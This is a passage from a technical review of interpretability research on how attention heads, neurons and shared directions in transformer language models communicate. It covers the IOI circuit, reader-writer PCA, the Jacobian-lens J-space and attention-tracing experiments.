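Wang also used the map to rank neurons by their total overlap with the five induction heads in GPT-2 small. Freezing the top 100 neurons removed less than 1% of the induction gain, but freezing the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, against a median of 0.1% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. This is in some ways a better test of the map than the community experiment, because it starts from particular heads and uses the overlap to choose the neurons they read from. In Pythia-160M, freezing the top 1,000 removed 37.1% of the gain, against 5.1% for random sets, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats.

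### Possible connections and actual traffic

A map of weights shows where information could pass between components. Wang says plainly that it charts "potential connectivity, not traffic".

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the weights with activity. For each pair of heads, they added up the norms of the three virtual weights. They also recorded the length of each head's output on every token in a large sample of text, then measured how strongly the two heads' output lengths were correlated after correcting for the length of the stream. Across all pairs, the weights and the activity were almost unrelated, with correlations of −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation was higher in some parts of the models, reaching 0.20 in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 small and 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia-160M.

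The connections may still be used despite these low figures, because a head could pass on a different name in every sentence without changing the length of its output. Li and colleagues' weight measure also differs from the one on Wang's map, because they did not divide by the norms of the heads' matrices.

Correlated activity is also weak evidence that components communicate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average correlation strength was 0.36 between heads in the same layer that share key and value matrices, and 0.18 between other heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer can't read one another's outputs, so their activity must be correlated because they have similar inputs. Similar inputs could also explain the correlations between many of the wired neurons in GPT-2 small.

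Each community therefore needs its own ablation test, but Wang ablated only one of the five in GPT-2 small, choosing it because its function was already known. The other four may not be functional units. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) shows how a convincing cluster can fail this test. Xu grouped heads by how sharply they attended on the same texts, then removed one group at a time. In two ordinary models with about a billion parameters, removing the groups damaged predictions more than removing random heads did. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, the grouping was about three standard deviations better than chance, yet removing the chosen heads lowered the loss.

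Ablating heads, even successfully, doesn't show which directions carried the signal. Freezing a head removes everything in its output that varies with the text, including the parts that the readers on the map hardly pick up. The copying could have depended on directions that contribute little to the score, or on routes through other components. Wang's separate experiment of deleting two directions from the whole stream does test directions, but it affects every reader at once. Testing a single connection on the map would require removing only the part of the writer's output that lies in the reader's read subspace, and only from that reader's input.

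## Do components share a few directions or keep to their own?

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small can't all have separate subspaces, so they have to share directions, either evenly or unevenly. To measure how evenly, we can take any direction in the stream, find the fraction of its squared length that lies in each head's key subspace, and add up the fractions over all the heads. This total always averages 144 × 64/768 = 12 over all directions. If the heads spread out evenly, every direction has a total of 12, and a different small group of heads can read each one. If most heads read the same few directions, those directions have totals close to 144, and the others average slightly less than 12.

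In experiments, deleting a direction that few components read should disturb only the tasks those components perform, while deleting one that most heads read could damage almost everything the model does.

### Heads with similar jobs

Yamagiwa and colleagues used the projection kernel to compare subspaces of the same kind, such as the query subspaces of two heads. Of the 16 combinations of weights they examined, pairs of query subspaces differed most from random subspaces. On average, two heads with the same known function had a larger kernel, meaning more overlap, than another pair about 81% of the time, against 50% by chance. Heads with the same function often sit in nearby layers, which may explain part of the difference.

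Attention heads can contribute to the same task without carrying the same information. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines this in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each layer has six heads of width 128, so the heads in one layer could in principle read entirely separate subspaces.

The study splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces. The pieces are trained so that only a few matter on any given text, and the model still works when researchers remove almost any combination of the others. Each piece of a layer's query matrix reads a single direction of the stream but can contribute to the queries of all six heads.

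In the layer the study examined most closely, attention to the previous token depends largely on one query piece, which matters on 97% of tokens, and one key piece, which matters on nearly 100%. Both have their largest weights in head 1, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but they also have substantial weights in other heads. That spread is weak evidence of a shared function, because the method lets every piece span all the heads. The ablation results are more convincing, because removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

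These heads therefore share a direction that helps determine where they attend. This direction probably carries little information about the text, because the piece that reads it matters on almost every token. The preference for recent tokens comes from the rotary embedding.

To find out whether the heads also copy the same information, the study compares the read and write subspaces of their OV matrices. For heads $a$ and $b$, the similarity is

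$$S = \frac{\langle M_a, M_b \rangle_F}{\|M_a\|_F\,\|M_b\|_F}, \qquad M^{\text{read}} = \mathrm{OV}^{\top}\,\mathrm{OV}, \qquad M^{\text{write}} = \mathrm{OV}\,\mathrm{OV}^{\top}$$

where $\langle M_a, M_b \rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The similarity is 1 if the two heads use the same directions in the same proportions, and 0 if their subspaces are perpendicular. Two random heads of this size would score about 128/897 ≈ 0.143.

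The researchers first weight each OV matrix by how much the stream varies along each direction, so overlap along directions where the stream hardly varies counts for little. With this weighting, the overlap expected by chance has no simple formula, so they estimate it by applying the same weighting to random matrices.

The heads' read subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and their write subspaces about as much or slightly more. Head 1's read subspaces overlapped much less than chance with those of some other heads, but close to chance with those of heads 0 and 2. The study calls these effects "very weak". They suggest that heads with a common attention pattern read somewhat different information, which would let the layer move more information than a single head could. The heads still write to largely different subspaces, because even random heads overlap little.

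A second behaviour in the same layer shows a similar pattern. Several heads attend to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks, each over a different range of distances. These heads also share a query piece and a key piece. Their read subspaces are not very similar, but their write subspaces are somewhat more similar than expected by chance. Both results come from one layer of one small model, so they are only weak evidence of how heads generally divide the stream.

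### Head 4.7 and other hubs

Head 4.7 stood out as a hub in Yamagiwa and colleagues' map of GPT-2 small. To find other hubs, they gave each head an inlet score, based on its largest projection kernels with earlier heads, and an outlet score, based on its largest with later heads. Head 4.7 has the highest inlet score for values and the highest outlet score for keys. The highest inlet scores are mostly in middle and late layers, and the highest outlet scores are mostly in early and middle layers. Several other heads that attend mostly to their own position also rank high, and BLOOM-560M has hubs of this kind too.

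This is evidence that many heads share directions, but it doesn't show that head 4.7 relays information between them. If earlier heads write to the same directions later heads read, any head that reads and writes along those directions will look like a hub, even if removing it changes nothing.

Wang found a similar division by depth on the communication map. Most heads in layers 0 and 1 write output that many later heads read, while most heads in the middle and later layers read from many earlier ones.

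Induction heads are more selective, at least about neurons. Wang averaged each head's overlap with the 200 neurons that write most strongly to it. Four of the five induction heads had one of the three lowest averages among the 12 heads in their layer. Of each induction head's 200 neurons, 76 to 142 were in layer 4, which also contains the previous-token head 4.11.

### Finding the most widely used directions

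Wang developed *reader-writer PCA* to find the directions that heads share, which scores for pairs of heads do not identify. The method applies principal component analysis to a model's weights instead of its activations.

Let $X$ be a head's query, key, value or output matrix, transposed if necessary so that it has one row for each dimension of the stream. For a direction $v$ of length one, the squared coupling coefficient is $\|X^{\top}v\|^2 / \|X\|_F^2$, the share of the matrix's squared gain that lies along $v$. Wang adds up these shares over all the heads' matrices, the embedding, the unembedding and, where the model has one, the matrix of position vectors:

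$$v^{\top} S\, v = \sum_X \frac{\|X^{\top} v\|^2}{\|X\|_F^2}, \qquad S = \sum_X \frac{X X^{\top}}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

Dividing by the squared norm gives every matrix equal weight. The first eigenvector of $S$ is the direction with the highest total, the second is the direction with the highest total among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. Suppose a stream has two dimensions, and three matrices have 90%, 80% and 10% of their squared gain along the first axis and the rest along the second. The totals are then 1.8 and 1.2. If $S$ has no off-diagonal entries, the first eigenvector is the first axis.

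GPT-2 small has 576 head matrices and three others, so the totals for 768 perpendicular directions add up to 579. An even distribution would give each direction about 0.75. The actual totals decline smoothly, so some directions are more widely used than others, but no clear gap separates a small shared group from the rest. This pattern falls between components sharing a few directions and each keeping to its own.

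From the ten directions with the highest totals, Wang keeps the two whose overlap with the position vectors is largest relative to their overlap with the token embeddings. Wang reasons that induction must use positions, and that deleting directions full of token information would harm all kinds of predictions.

Pythia models use rotary embeddings, so they have no position vectors. For these models, Wang ran 32 sequences of random tokens, averaged the stream at each position in a middle layer, and subtracted the overall average. The final choice of directions in Pythia therefore depends on activations as well as weights.

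Wang deletes the plane spanned by the two directions by putting them in the columns of a matrix $V$ and replacing every stream vector $x$ with $x - VV^{\top}x$, before each layer and before the unembedding. The table compares this plane with four others. Activation PCA uses the two directions along which the stream varies most on ordinary text. The outlier plane contains the two coordinates with the largest typical values. Positional PCA uses the two main directions of the position vectors, or of the estimates that replace them. The last column gives the median for five random planes. Each entry shows how much of the induction gain the deletion destroyed, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

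| Model | Reader-writer PCA | Positional PCA | Outlier plane | Activation PCA | Random plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / 1.6 | 31.3% / 0.4 | 57.5% / 4.2 | 87.4% / 7.0 | 0.2% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / 3.4 | 2.3% / 0.1 | 71.2% / 5.1 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 1.3% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / 1.3 | 2.0% / 0.0 | −19.0% / 1.8 | 86.6% / 3.4 | 0.1% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% / 8.1 | 32.1% / 4.2 | 35.4% / 2.4 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 3.0% / 0.2 |
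| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / 9.7 | 87.9% / 6.5 | 83.5% / 6.9 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / 8.6 | 68.1% / 9.3 | 36.5% / 8.4 | 84.5% / 8.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |

Wang left out GPT-Neo-125M because deleting random planes already destroyed 60% to 98% of its induction gain. In the other models, reader-writer PCA was the only method that destroyed more than 80% of the gain every time.

### How specific is the damage?

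Deleting Wang's two directions also raises the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 3.7 to about 16,000. In the three Pythia models, the loss rises by 8.1 to 9.7 nats from a normal level of a few nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so after the deletion these models predict ordinary text about as badly as uniform guessing. Such a model would fail at almost any task, so we can learn little about copying from its failure to copy.

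The GPT-2 models provide better evidence, particularly GPT-2 large. Deleting its outlier plane raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.8 nats but barely affected copying, with the loss on the repeated block of random tokens rising only from 0.26 to 0.46. The induction gain increased because the loss on the first block rose by more. Deleting Wang's plane did less damage to ordinary text (1.3 nats) but raised the loss on the repeated block to 10.25. So general damage of this size doesn't necessarily stop copying, and the two directions in Wang's plane seem to matter for copying in particular.

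In GPT-2 small, deleting the plane is less specific to induction than freezing the community of 30 heads. Both remove similar shares of the induction gain, but deleting the plane raises the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, compared with 0.51 for freezing the heads. We would expect this if many heads outside the community also use the two directions.

In the GPT-2 models, reader-writer PCA destroys a similar share of the gain to activation PCA while raising the text loss less than half as much. In the Pythia models, it raises the text loss more than activation PCA does. In Pythia-2.8B, positional PCA destroys slightly more of the gain while raising the text loss much less.

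Random planes are a weak control, because few components depend heavily on a random direction. A better control would be to delete other pairs from the same ten widely used directions. Wang deleted one such pair in Pythia-160M, the two directions with the highest totals, and this destroyed only 46% of the gain. So copying in this model does not depend most on the directions that heads use most.

It is also unclear what information the two selected directions carry. If they mattered only because they hold position information, deleting the directions found by positional PCA should do at least as much damage, but in GPT-2 medium and large this destroys only about 2% of the gain. In Pythia, the rotation inside each head already supplies relative positions. In Pythia-6.9B, Wang's plane also includes a direction close to the outlier plane (cosine 0.84), so deleting Wang's plane may change the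 normalisation factor for every component that reads the stream, as well as remove information.

### A shared set of directions that is not a subspace

A component that reads two fixed directions gets at most two numbers per token. Components could share much more through a large common set of directions if only a few of those directions were active at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes read from one shared store.

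They find the directions with the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change to the stream at position $t$ would change the final stream at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The result is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. They average this matrix over positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

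Multiplying the unembedding matrix by $J_\ell$ gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Ignoring the final normalisation, the vector for "red" is the direction in which a small push to the stream most increases the logit of "red", on average, at the current position or later ones. Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular text. For example, if a push raises the logit by 2 in one text and lowers it by 2 in another, the two effects cancel.

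There are more of these lens vectors than dimensions, and in the middle layers they span most of the stream, so their span would exclude very little. Gurnee and colleagues instead define the *J-space* as the set of all sums of nonnegative multiples of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25.

The J-space is not a subspace. Suppose a two-dimensional stream has the lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the J-space contains only nonnegative multiples of a single lens vector. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin. It contains (2, 0) and (0, 3) but not their sum, (2, 3), and it doesn't contain (−2, 0). Principal angles and the projection kernel compare subspaces, so they don't apply to the J-space.

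Between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, around 25 lens vectors are typically active at a token. Together they explain at most 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random vectors would, but they strongly affect what the model can report. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had the model think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every token position, they replaced part of that item's representation with the corresponding part for another item. Swapping the J-space parts, which made up 6% to 7% of the variance of the concepts' vectors, brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining parts, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

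Removing the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, across the widest range of layers tested, reduced accuracy on questions that require two steps of reasoning almost to zero but hardly changed scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. The J-space therefore seems to matter much more for some tasks than for others, even though many components read it.

### How widely do components read the J-space?

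Gurnee and colleagues first measured how strongly the next MLP layer responds to a lens vector. They fed the vector alone to the MLP and divided the length of the output by the median output length for random directions. For comparison, they did the same with the output weights of neurons in the preceding layer.

They also used the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild stream vectors from a few active features. They sorted these features by how closely each aligned with a few lens vectors, took six groups of equal size, and found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. In another test, they matched neurons against an equal mix of lens vectors and the weights of neurons in adjacent layers.

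| Measurement | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Response of the next MLP, where random directions score 1 | about 10 for lens vectors | about 1 for neurons' output weights |
| Neurons whose best match is in a given group of features, 17% by chance | up to 42% for the group closest to lens vectors | 6% for the group least aligned with them |
| Neurons whose best match is a lens vector, 50% by chance | 60–65% in the middle layers | about 15% in earlier layers |

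The neurons' input weights match the J-space best soon after it forms, while their output weights match it best in later layers. Many neurons therefore seem to read from it early, and more of them write to it closer to the model's output.

Part of the strong MLP response may come from how the lens works. The averaged Jacobian includes the effect of the next MLP, so it favours directions that this MLP amplifies. Multiplying the Jacobian by random vectors instead of the unembedding would show how much of the tenfold response this explains. The autoencoder features are a partial check because a separate method finds them, but the researchers still used the lens to sort them. Feeding an MLP one vector alone is also artificial, since an MLP normally reads that vector together with everything else in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues describe the measure as approximate.

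For attention, they used what they call a composition score, which differs from the score for pairs of heads. They multiplied each direction by every head's weights in the adjacent layer and calculated how much the lengths of the results varied between heads. A high score means that some heads respond to the direction much more strongly than others. Lens vectors scored far above random directions for value and output matrices, and by a smaller margin for queries and keys. This is evidence that a specialised group of heads reads and writes these directions, rather than all heads using them equally.

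They identified that group by looking for heads whose OV matrices amplify lens vectors and keep them recognisable, so that the output for "red" still points more towards the vector for "red" than towards the vectors for other tokens. They selected the top 1% of heads in the middle layers. As controls, they repeated the selection for a randomly rotated copy of the lens vectors, for neurons' output weights and for autoencoder features. The heads selected for lens vectors scored clearly higher on both criteria than those selected for any control. Among the controls, features closely aligned with the lens vectors came closest to those scores.

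Setting the outputs of these heads to zero changed the contents of the J-space more than it changed the model's immediate predictions. In the most affected layers, 67% of the 25 strongest lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% with random heads removed. In another test, the researchers added a lens vector to the stream during the user's message and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model named the concept in 54% of trials with all its heads and in 9% without the selected heads. Removing random heads did not lower the rate.

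## Do known pairs of heads communicate along one or two directions?

The IOI circuit is a good place to look for the directions that carry information between heads, because experiments had already shown which of its heads depend on which others.

### The heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a three-step procedure: find the names, rule out any that occur twice, and output the one left. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main heads do the following.

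| Heads | Where they write | Where they attend | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads, such as 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 | second "John" | the token after the first "John" | much the same |
| S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | which name to avoid |
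| Name-mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | the name itself |

The duplicate-token heads affect the inhibition heads mainly through V-composition, and the inhibition heads affect the name movers through Q-composition. The induction heads depend on the previous-token heads 4.11 and 2.2 through K-composition.

To find these links, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they call *path patching*. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They then fed one head's output from the second run only to a chosen reader, such as the name movers' queries, while every other head kept its output from the first run. If the logit of "Mary" then fell relative to that of "John", the link mattered. Because the method recomputes the MLPs, part of the effect may pass through an MLP between the two heads. Path patching also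 replaces the head's whole output, so it doesn't show which of the 64 write directions the reader uses.

The inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" in two ways. They could pass on the name itself, or they could pass on where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which the names were different or the first two names had swapped places. The resulting difference between the two names' logits was roughly

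$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the opposite one, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore matters more than the name. When they reversed the position signal alone, the measured difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name.

### Deleting one component

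One SVD component of each inhibition head's weights, such as 8.6.2, dominates the head's composition score with the name mover 9.9. To test whether these components matter when the model runs, Merullo and colleagues defined an *inhibition score*, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. If the head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.1 to the first "John", the score is 0.7.

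They then deleted one component at a time by setting its gain to zero, which changes the head's OV matrix to

$$\mathrm{OV}' = \mathrm{OV} - \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

and leaves its other 63 components intact. Deleting the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%. Head 7.3 was the exception, with little effect.

These drops are modest, but the other three inhibition heads were still sending their own signals. A second experiment removed that redundancy by keeping only one component in each of the four inhibition heads. The average inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when the kept components were those that best match head 9.9, and to 0.04 when they were those with the largest gains. So four of the 256 components preserve nearly half of the effect, and they are not the ones the heads amplify most. The rest of the effect must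 depend on other components or on several acting together.

### Choosing the name by hand

Deleting a component shows that it matters but not what it represents. Merullo and colleagues therefore replaced an inhibition head's whole output with $\alpha u$, a multiple of one output direction $u$, and varied $\alpha$. They used 200 IOI prompts, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first.

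Lowering $\alpha$ for component 8.10.1 strengthened inhibition when the repeated name came first and weakened it when the correct name came first. Raising $\alpha$ did the opposite. So in both sets of prompts, a low value steers head 9.9 away from the first name and a high value steers it away from the second. Neither random heads nor components outside the channel, such as 8.3.0, had this effect.

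The vector $u$ comes from the weights and is the same for every prompt. Replacing the head's output also discards anything the head read from "John". Changing $\alpha$ from low to high therefore adds no information about the names in the sentence, but it changes which name head 9.9 avoids.

The formula for attention scores shows what else this requires. Ignoring normalisation, adding $\alpha u$ at the final position changes the gap between the scores of the first and second names by

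$$\alpha\, u^{\top}\,\mathrm{QK}\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the streams at the two names. If the same sign of $\alpha$ favours the first name whatever the names are, $x_1$ and $x_2$ must usually differ in the same way along the direction that this product reads. The stream at each name must therefore contain some mark of its order, which earlier components wrote there. The inhibition head supplies a pointer, and the name mover matches the pointer to these marks.

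The link from the duplicate-token head 3.0 uses two components, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. On long sequences of random tokens, their directions separate repeated tokens from new ones fairly well. Merullo and colleagues could also change which name head 9.9 avoided by adding or removing this two-dimensional signal at one of the names, just before the inhibition heads.

They next tested the model's answers as well as its attention. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that changing activations inside a subspace can give misleading results, so they used two measures for which that paper gives reference values. Moving the signal along the inhibition directions from one prompt to a nearly identical one removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the names and switched the answer in 35% of cases. A single direction optimised for the task removed 111.5% of the difference and switched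 the answer in 45.1% of cases.

For comparison, when Wang and colleagues reversed the position signal in the heads' full outputs, they saw a 128% fall, from 3.55 to −0.99. The two experiments used different prompts, but the comparison suggests that a few directions carry most, though not all, of the position signal.

### Pointing into a longer list

The mechanism is useful beyond sentences with two names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium and described part of it as a general procedure for copying from a list of options. On web text, the inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are active mainly in lists, where they attend to items that have already appeared.

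Merullo and colleagues therefore designed a *laundry list* task. Each prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in a new order, and the model must supply the missing object. If the first sentence lists a pencil, a cup and a ball, and the second mentions the ball and the pencil, the answer is "cup". They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

Scaling a single component could make head 9.9 attend to the first or last object, but not reliably to those in between. Varying the main components of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together could make it select any object in a short list. Head 7.3 was left out because it had mattered least. Each component took 21 values, giving 9,261 settings for each list length. The settings that selected a given object formed a connected region in the three-dimensional space of settings, and longer lists divided this space into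 more and thinner wedges. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges began to fragment.

Merullo and colleagues propose that this crowding helps explain why the model fails on long lists. To test this, they set the three components to a point in the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on lists of three and to about 51% on lists of eight, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on lists of four.

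The researchers supplied the position of the right answer, so the gain shows that the channel can select an object and that the model often fails to set it correctly by itself. Crowding can't fully explain the errors, because the unmodified model gets about half the lists of four wrong, well before the regions fragment. It better explains why accuracy on lists of eight stays low even with the correct position supplied. Larger models, up to Pythia-6.9B, also get worse as lists grow, but more slowly. The researchers didn't check whether these models use the same mechanism.

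### Why induction heads showed no such channel

Merullo and colleagues found no component that stood out for K-composition between the previous-token head 4.11 and the induction head 5.5, although path patching and Wang's communication map both support a link between the two heads.

This is probably because the link has to carry more information. An inhibition head only has to indicate the first or the second name. An induction head must match the current token with an earlier copy of that token, for any of about 50,000 tokens, and one direction can't do that. Along a single pair of directions, the attention score is a number from the query multiplied by a number from the key. If three tokens have the numbers 1, 2 and 3 on both sides, a query of 2 gives scores of 2, 4 and 6. The third token scores highest even though the second is the match, and it would score highest for any positive query.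 Matching many tokens takes many directions, so no single component would stand out.

Duplicate-token heads have the same problem when they match a token to an earlier copy. Another method can count the directions these heads use, which gives us a way to check this explanation.

### Tracing a signal on one prompt

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, start from the head that reads from the residual stream instead of the head that writes to it. They split the reading head's QK matrix into its 64 pairs of directions and calculate how much each pair contributes to the attention score between two particular tokens. Unlike a composition score, the result depends on the text.

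They then discard the largest set of contributions that add up to zero or less. Suppose the contributions are 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, for a total of 13. The last four add up to −1, so they count as noise. The remaining 9 and 5 add up to 14, close to the true score. On 256 IOI prompts, heads that gave more than half their attention to one token usually needed 20 or fewer of the 64 pairs, and often only two or three. The pattern was similar on ordinary text.

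The number of pairs depends on what the head does. Head 8.6 consistently used about six, head 9.9 used more, and the previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one. The duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad range, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens. These results are consistent with the finding that head 8.6 writes its message mostly along one direction, because a single write direction can overlap with several of the directions that head 9.9 reads.

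To trace a signal, Franco and Crovella project the output of every earlier head onto the directions that the reading head used on that prompt. For head 9.9, projecting onto all 64 directions makes many heads look important, while projecting onto only the selected ones leaves mostly heads with a known role, and 8.6 is the strongest. They repeated the procedure backwards from the three name movers and kept only the most frequent links. The resulting network included 69% of the heads in the published circuit, and 52% of the network's heads were in that circuit. The extra heads may not be mistakes, since one of them, 2.8, attends to the verb and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6.

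They also tested individual links by removing the traced signal from the input of only one reader, which is far more specific than freezing a head. For almost every link, removing the signal lowered the logit difference and doubling the signal raised it. As a control, they made the same changes along an equal number of the reader's other directions. These edits are tiny, generally leaving a cosine similarity above 0.999 between the stream before and after. In some cases, removing the signal for all later readers did more damage than removing it for one, which suggests that several readers share it.

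The 2024 method has a weakness, because it also counts directions that raise every token's score equally, an effect that softmax cancels. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, address this by looking for the smallest set of writers and directions that account for a head's preference for one token. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the same work, define this preference as

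$$\text{score of the chosen token} - \text{average score of the others}$$

In both GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B, the method found signals that make heads attend to the first token of a text, as heads often do when they have nothing useful to move. These signals are at the token being attended to in GPT-2, and at the token that attends in Gemma. A low-dimensional signal can therefore make a head do nothing, as well as pass on information about the text.

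### Smaller traces in larger models

Subtracting an average only approximates softmax, which is most sensitive to the strongest competing tokens. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead use the attention weight itself. They define each candidate signal as the part of one component's output along one singular direction of the reading head. They rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold.

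The method also works with rotary position embeddings, which prevented Merullo and colleagues from computing composition scores for queries and keys in models such as Pythia. Franco and colleagues apply the rotation to the token vectors instead of the weights, so each head has a single QK matrix for all positions.

The table gives the average number of links in a trace of an IOI prompt and the share of signals that passed an interpretability test. For the test, a language model described each signal from the texts where it was strongest. A signal passed if a judge model accepted its description more often for such texts than for random ones.

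| Model | Links, 2025 method | Links, 2026 method | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

On three tasks, most of the signals used one singular direction. This is partly a result of the method, since every candidate has one direction by definition and the search stops as soon as attention falls below the threshold. A link counts as using more than one direction only if the search selects several candidates from the same writer. Removing one direction per writer is therefore often enough to break a head's attention, but other parts of the writer's output may also matter.

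The interpretability test is also lenient, yet more than two-thirds of the signals in Gemma failed it. The descriptions of these signals may have been poor, or the signals may have no simple meaning.

In the traces of GPT-2 small, head 9.9 received markedly different signals depending on which name came first. Their cosine similarity was negative, which is consistent with a position signal that is positive along one axis for one order and negative for the other. When the correct name came second, four heads marked it with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the final token. The scaling experiment implied this kind of order marker. When the correct name came first, though, the descriptions referred to more general features of sentence structure, so the signals in the two cases may not be exact opposites.

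In mGPT, a multilingual model, Franco and colleagues found that English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task used many of the same heads, but the signals between those heads were partly specific to each language.

### From a few heads to a general rule

The tracing methods all assume that messages lie along singular directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. It proves that if a head has to attend only when one feature is present in the query token and another in the key token, training gives it a rank-one QK matrix. The matrix's two singular directions match those two features if all the features are evenly spread through the space.

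For a head's singular directions to align with several pairs of features, the features must also be nearly perpendicular, because singular directions are perpendicular to each other. In a small model with one head and 100 features in 50 dimensions, training made the 40 features the head needed nearly perpendicular. In GPT-2 small, 144 heads share the same residual stream, and the features can't be arranged this way for every head at once. Alignment should therefore be weaker for heads that detect many features.

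In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) also found that heads tend to use more than one direction. They trained a mask that scales every singular direction in GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs, with a penalty for keeping directions that the task doesn't need. On IOI, removing about 91% of the directions lowered accuracy from 79% to 70%, but the name movers and inhibition heads each kept several. In name mover 9.6, one direction separates names from verbs such as "went" and "gave", another responds to names, and a third picks out the first token of the text.

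Merullo and colleagues also found a single inhibition direction in Pythia-160M, where inhibition head 6.6 communicates with a name mover mainly through component 6.6.2. But Pythia-160M is also a small model, the task is the same, and the order of two names is about the simplest message a head could send. The traces in Gemma-2 2B cover a larger model, but they include no test like the one with $\alpha$, in which researchers set the message by hand and predicted how the receiving head would respond.

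Finding a new channel without knowing the circuit in advance is harder still. When Merullo and colleagues searched the weights for other components that match name mover 9.9, the strongest match was 8.3.0, a component of head 8.3. Deleting it changed the inhibition score on IOI sentences by less than 0.01, so it plays almost no part in that task. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. After "eating", for example, it attends to an earlier "pork" but hardly to an unsuitable noun. Over such pairs, its attention averages about 35% on the suitable noun and 5% on the unsuitable one. Pushing the stream along the direction of 8.3.0 raised head 9.9's attention to the words head 8.3 attends to only from 9% to 12%, and not on every text.

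## When does changing a subspace give a false answer?

Changing part of an activation can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't keep the relevant information there, because the intervention can open a route to the output that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. This can mislead researchers, who often conclude from a changed answer that the information is in the part they changed. They can also make the opposite error, because a channel that the model does use can look unimportant when they remove it.

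### Patching part of an activation

*Activation patching* means running a model on one text while replacing some of its activations with those from a run on another text. *Subspace patching* replaces only the part that lies in a chosen subspace. If the activation is $x_A$ in the source run and $x_B$ in the run that receives the patch, the new activation is

$$x_B' = x_B + VV^{\top}(x_A - x_B)$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. If the subspace is the first axis, patching from (3, 4) into (1, 2) gives (3, 2).

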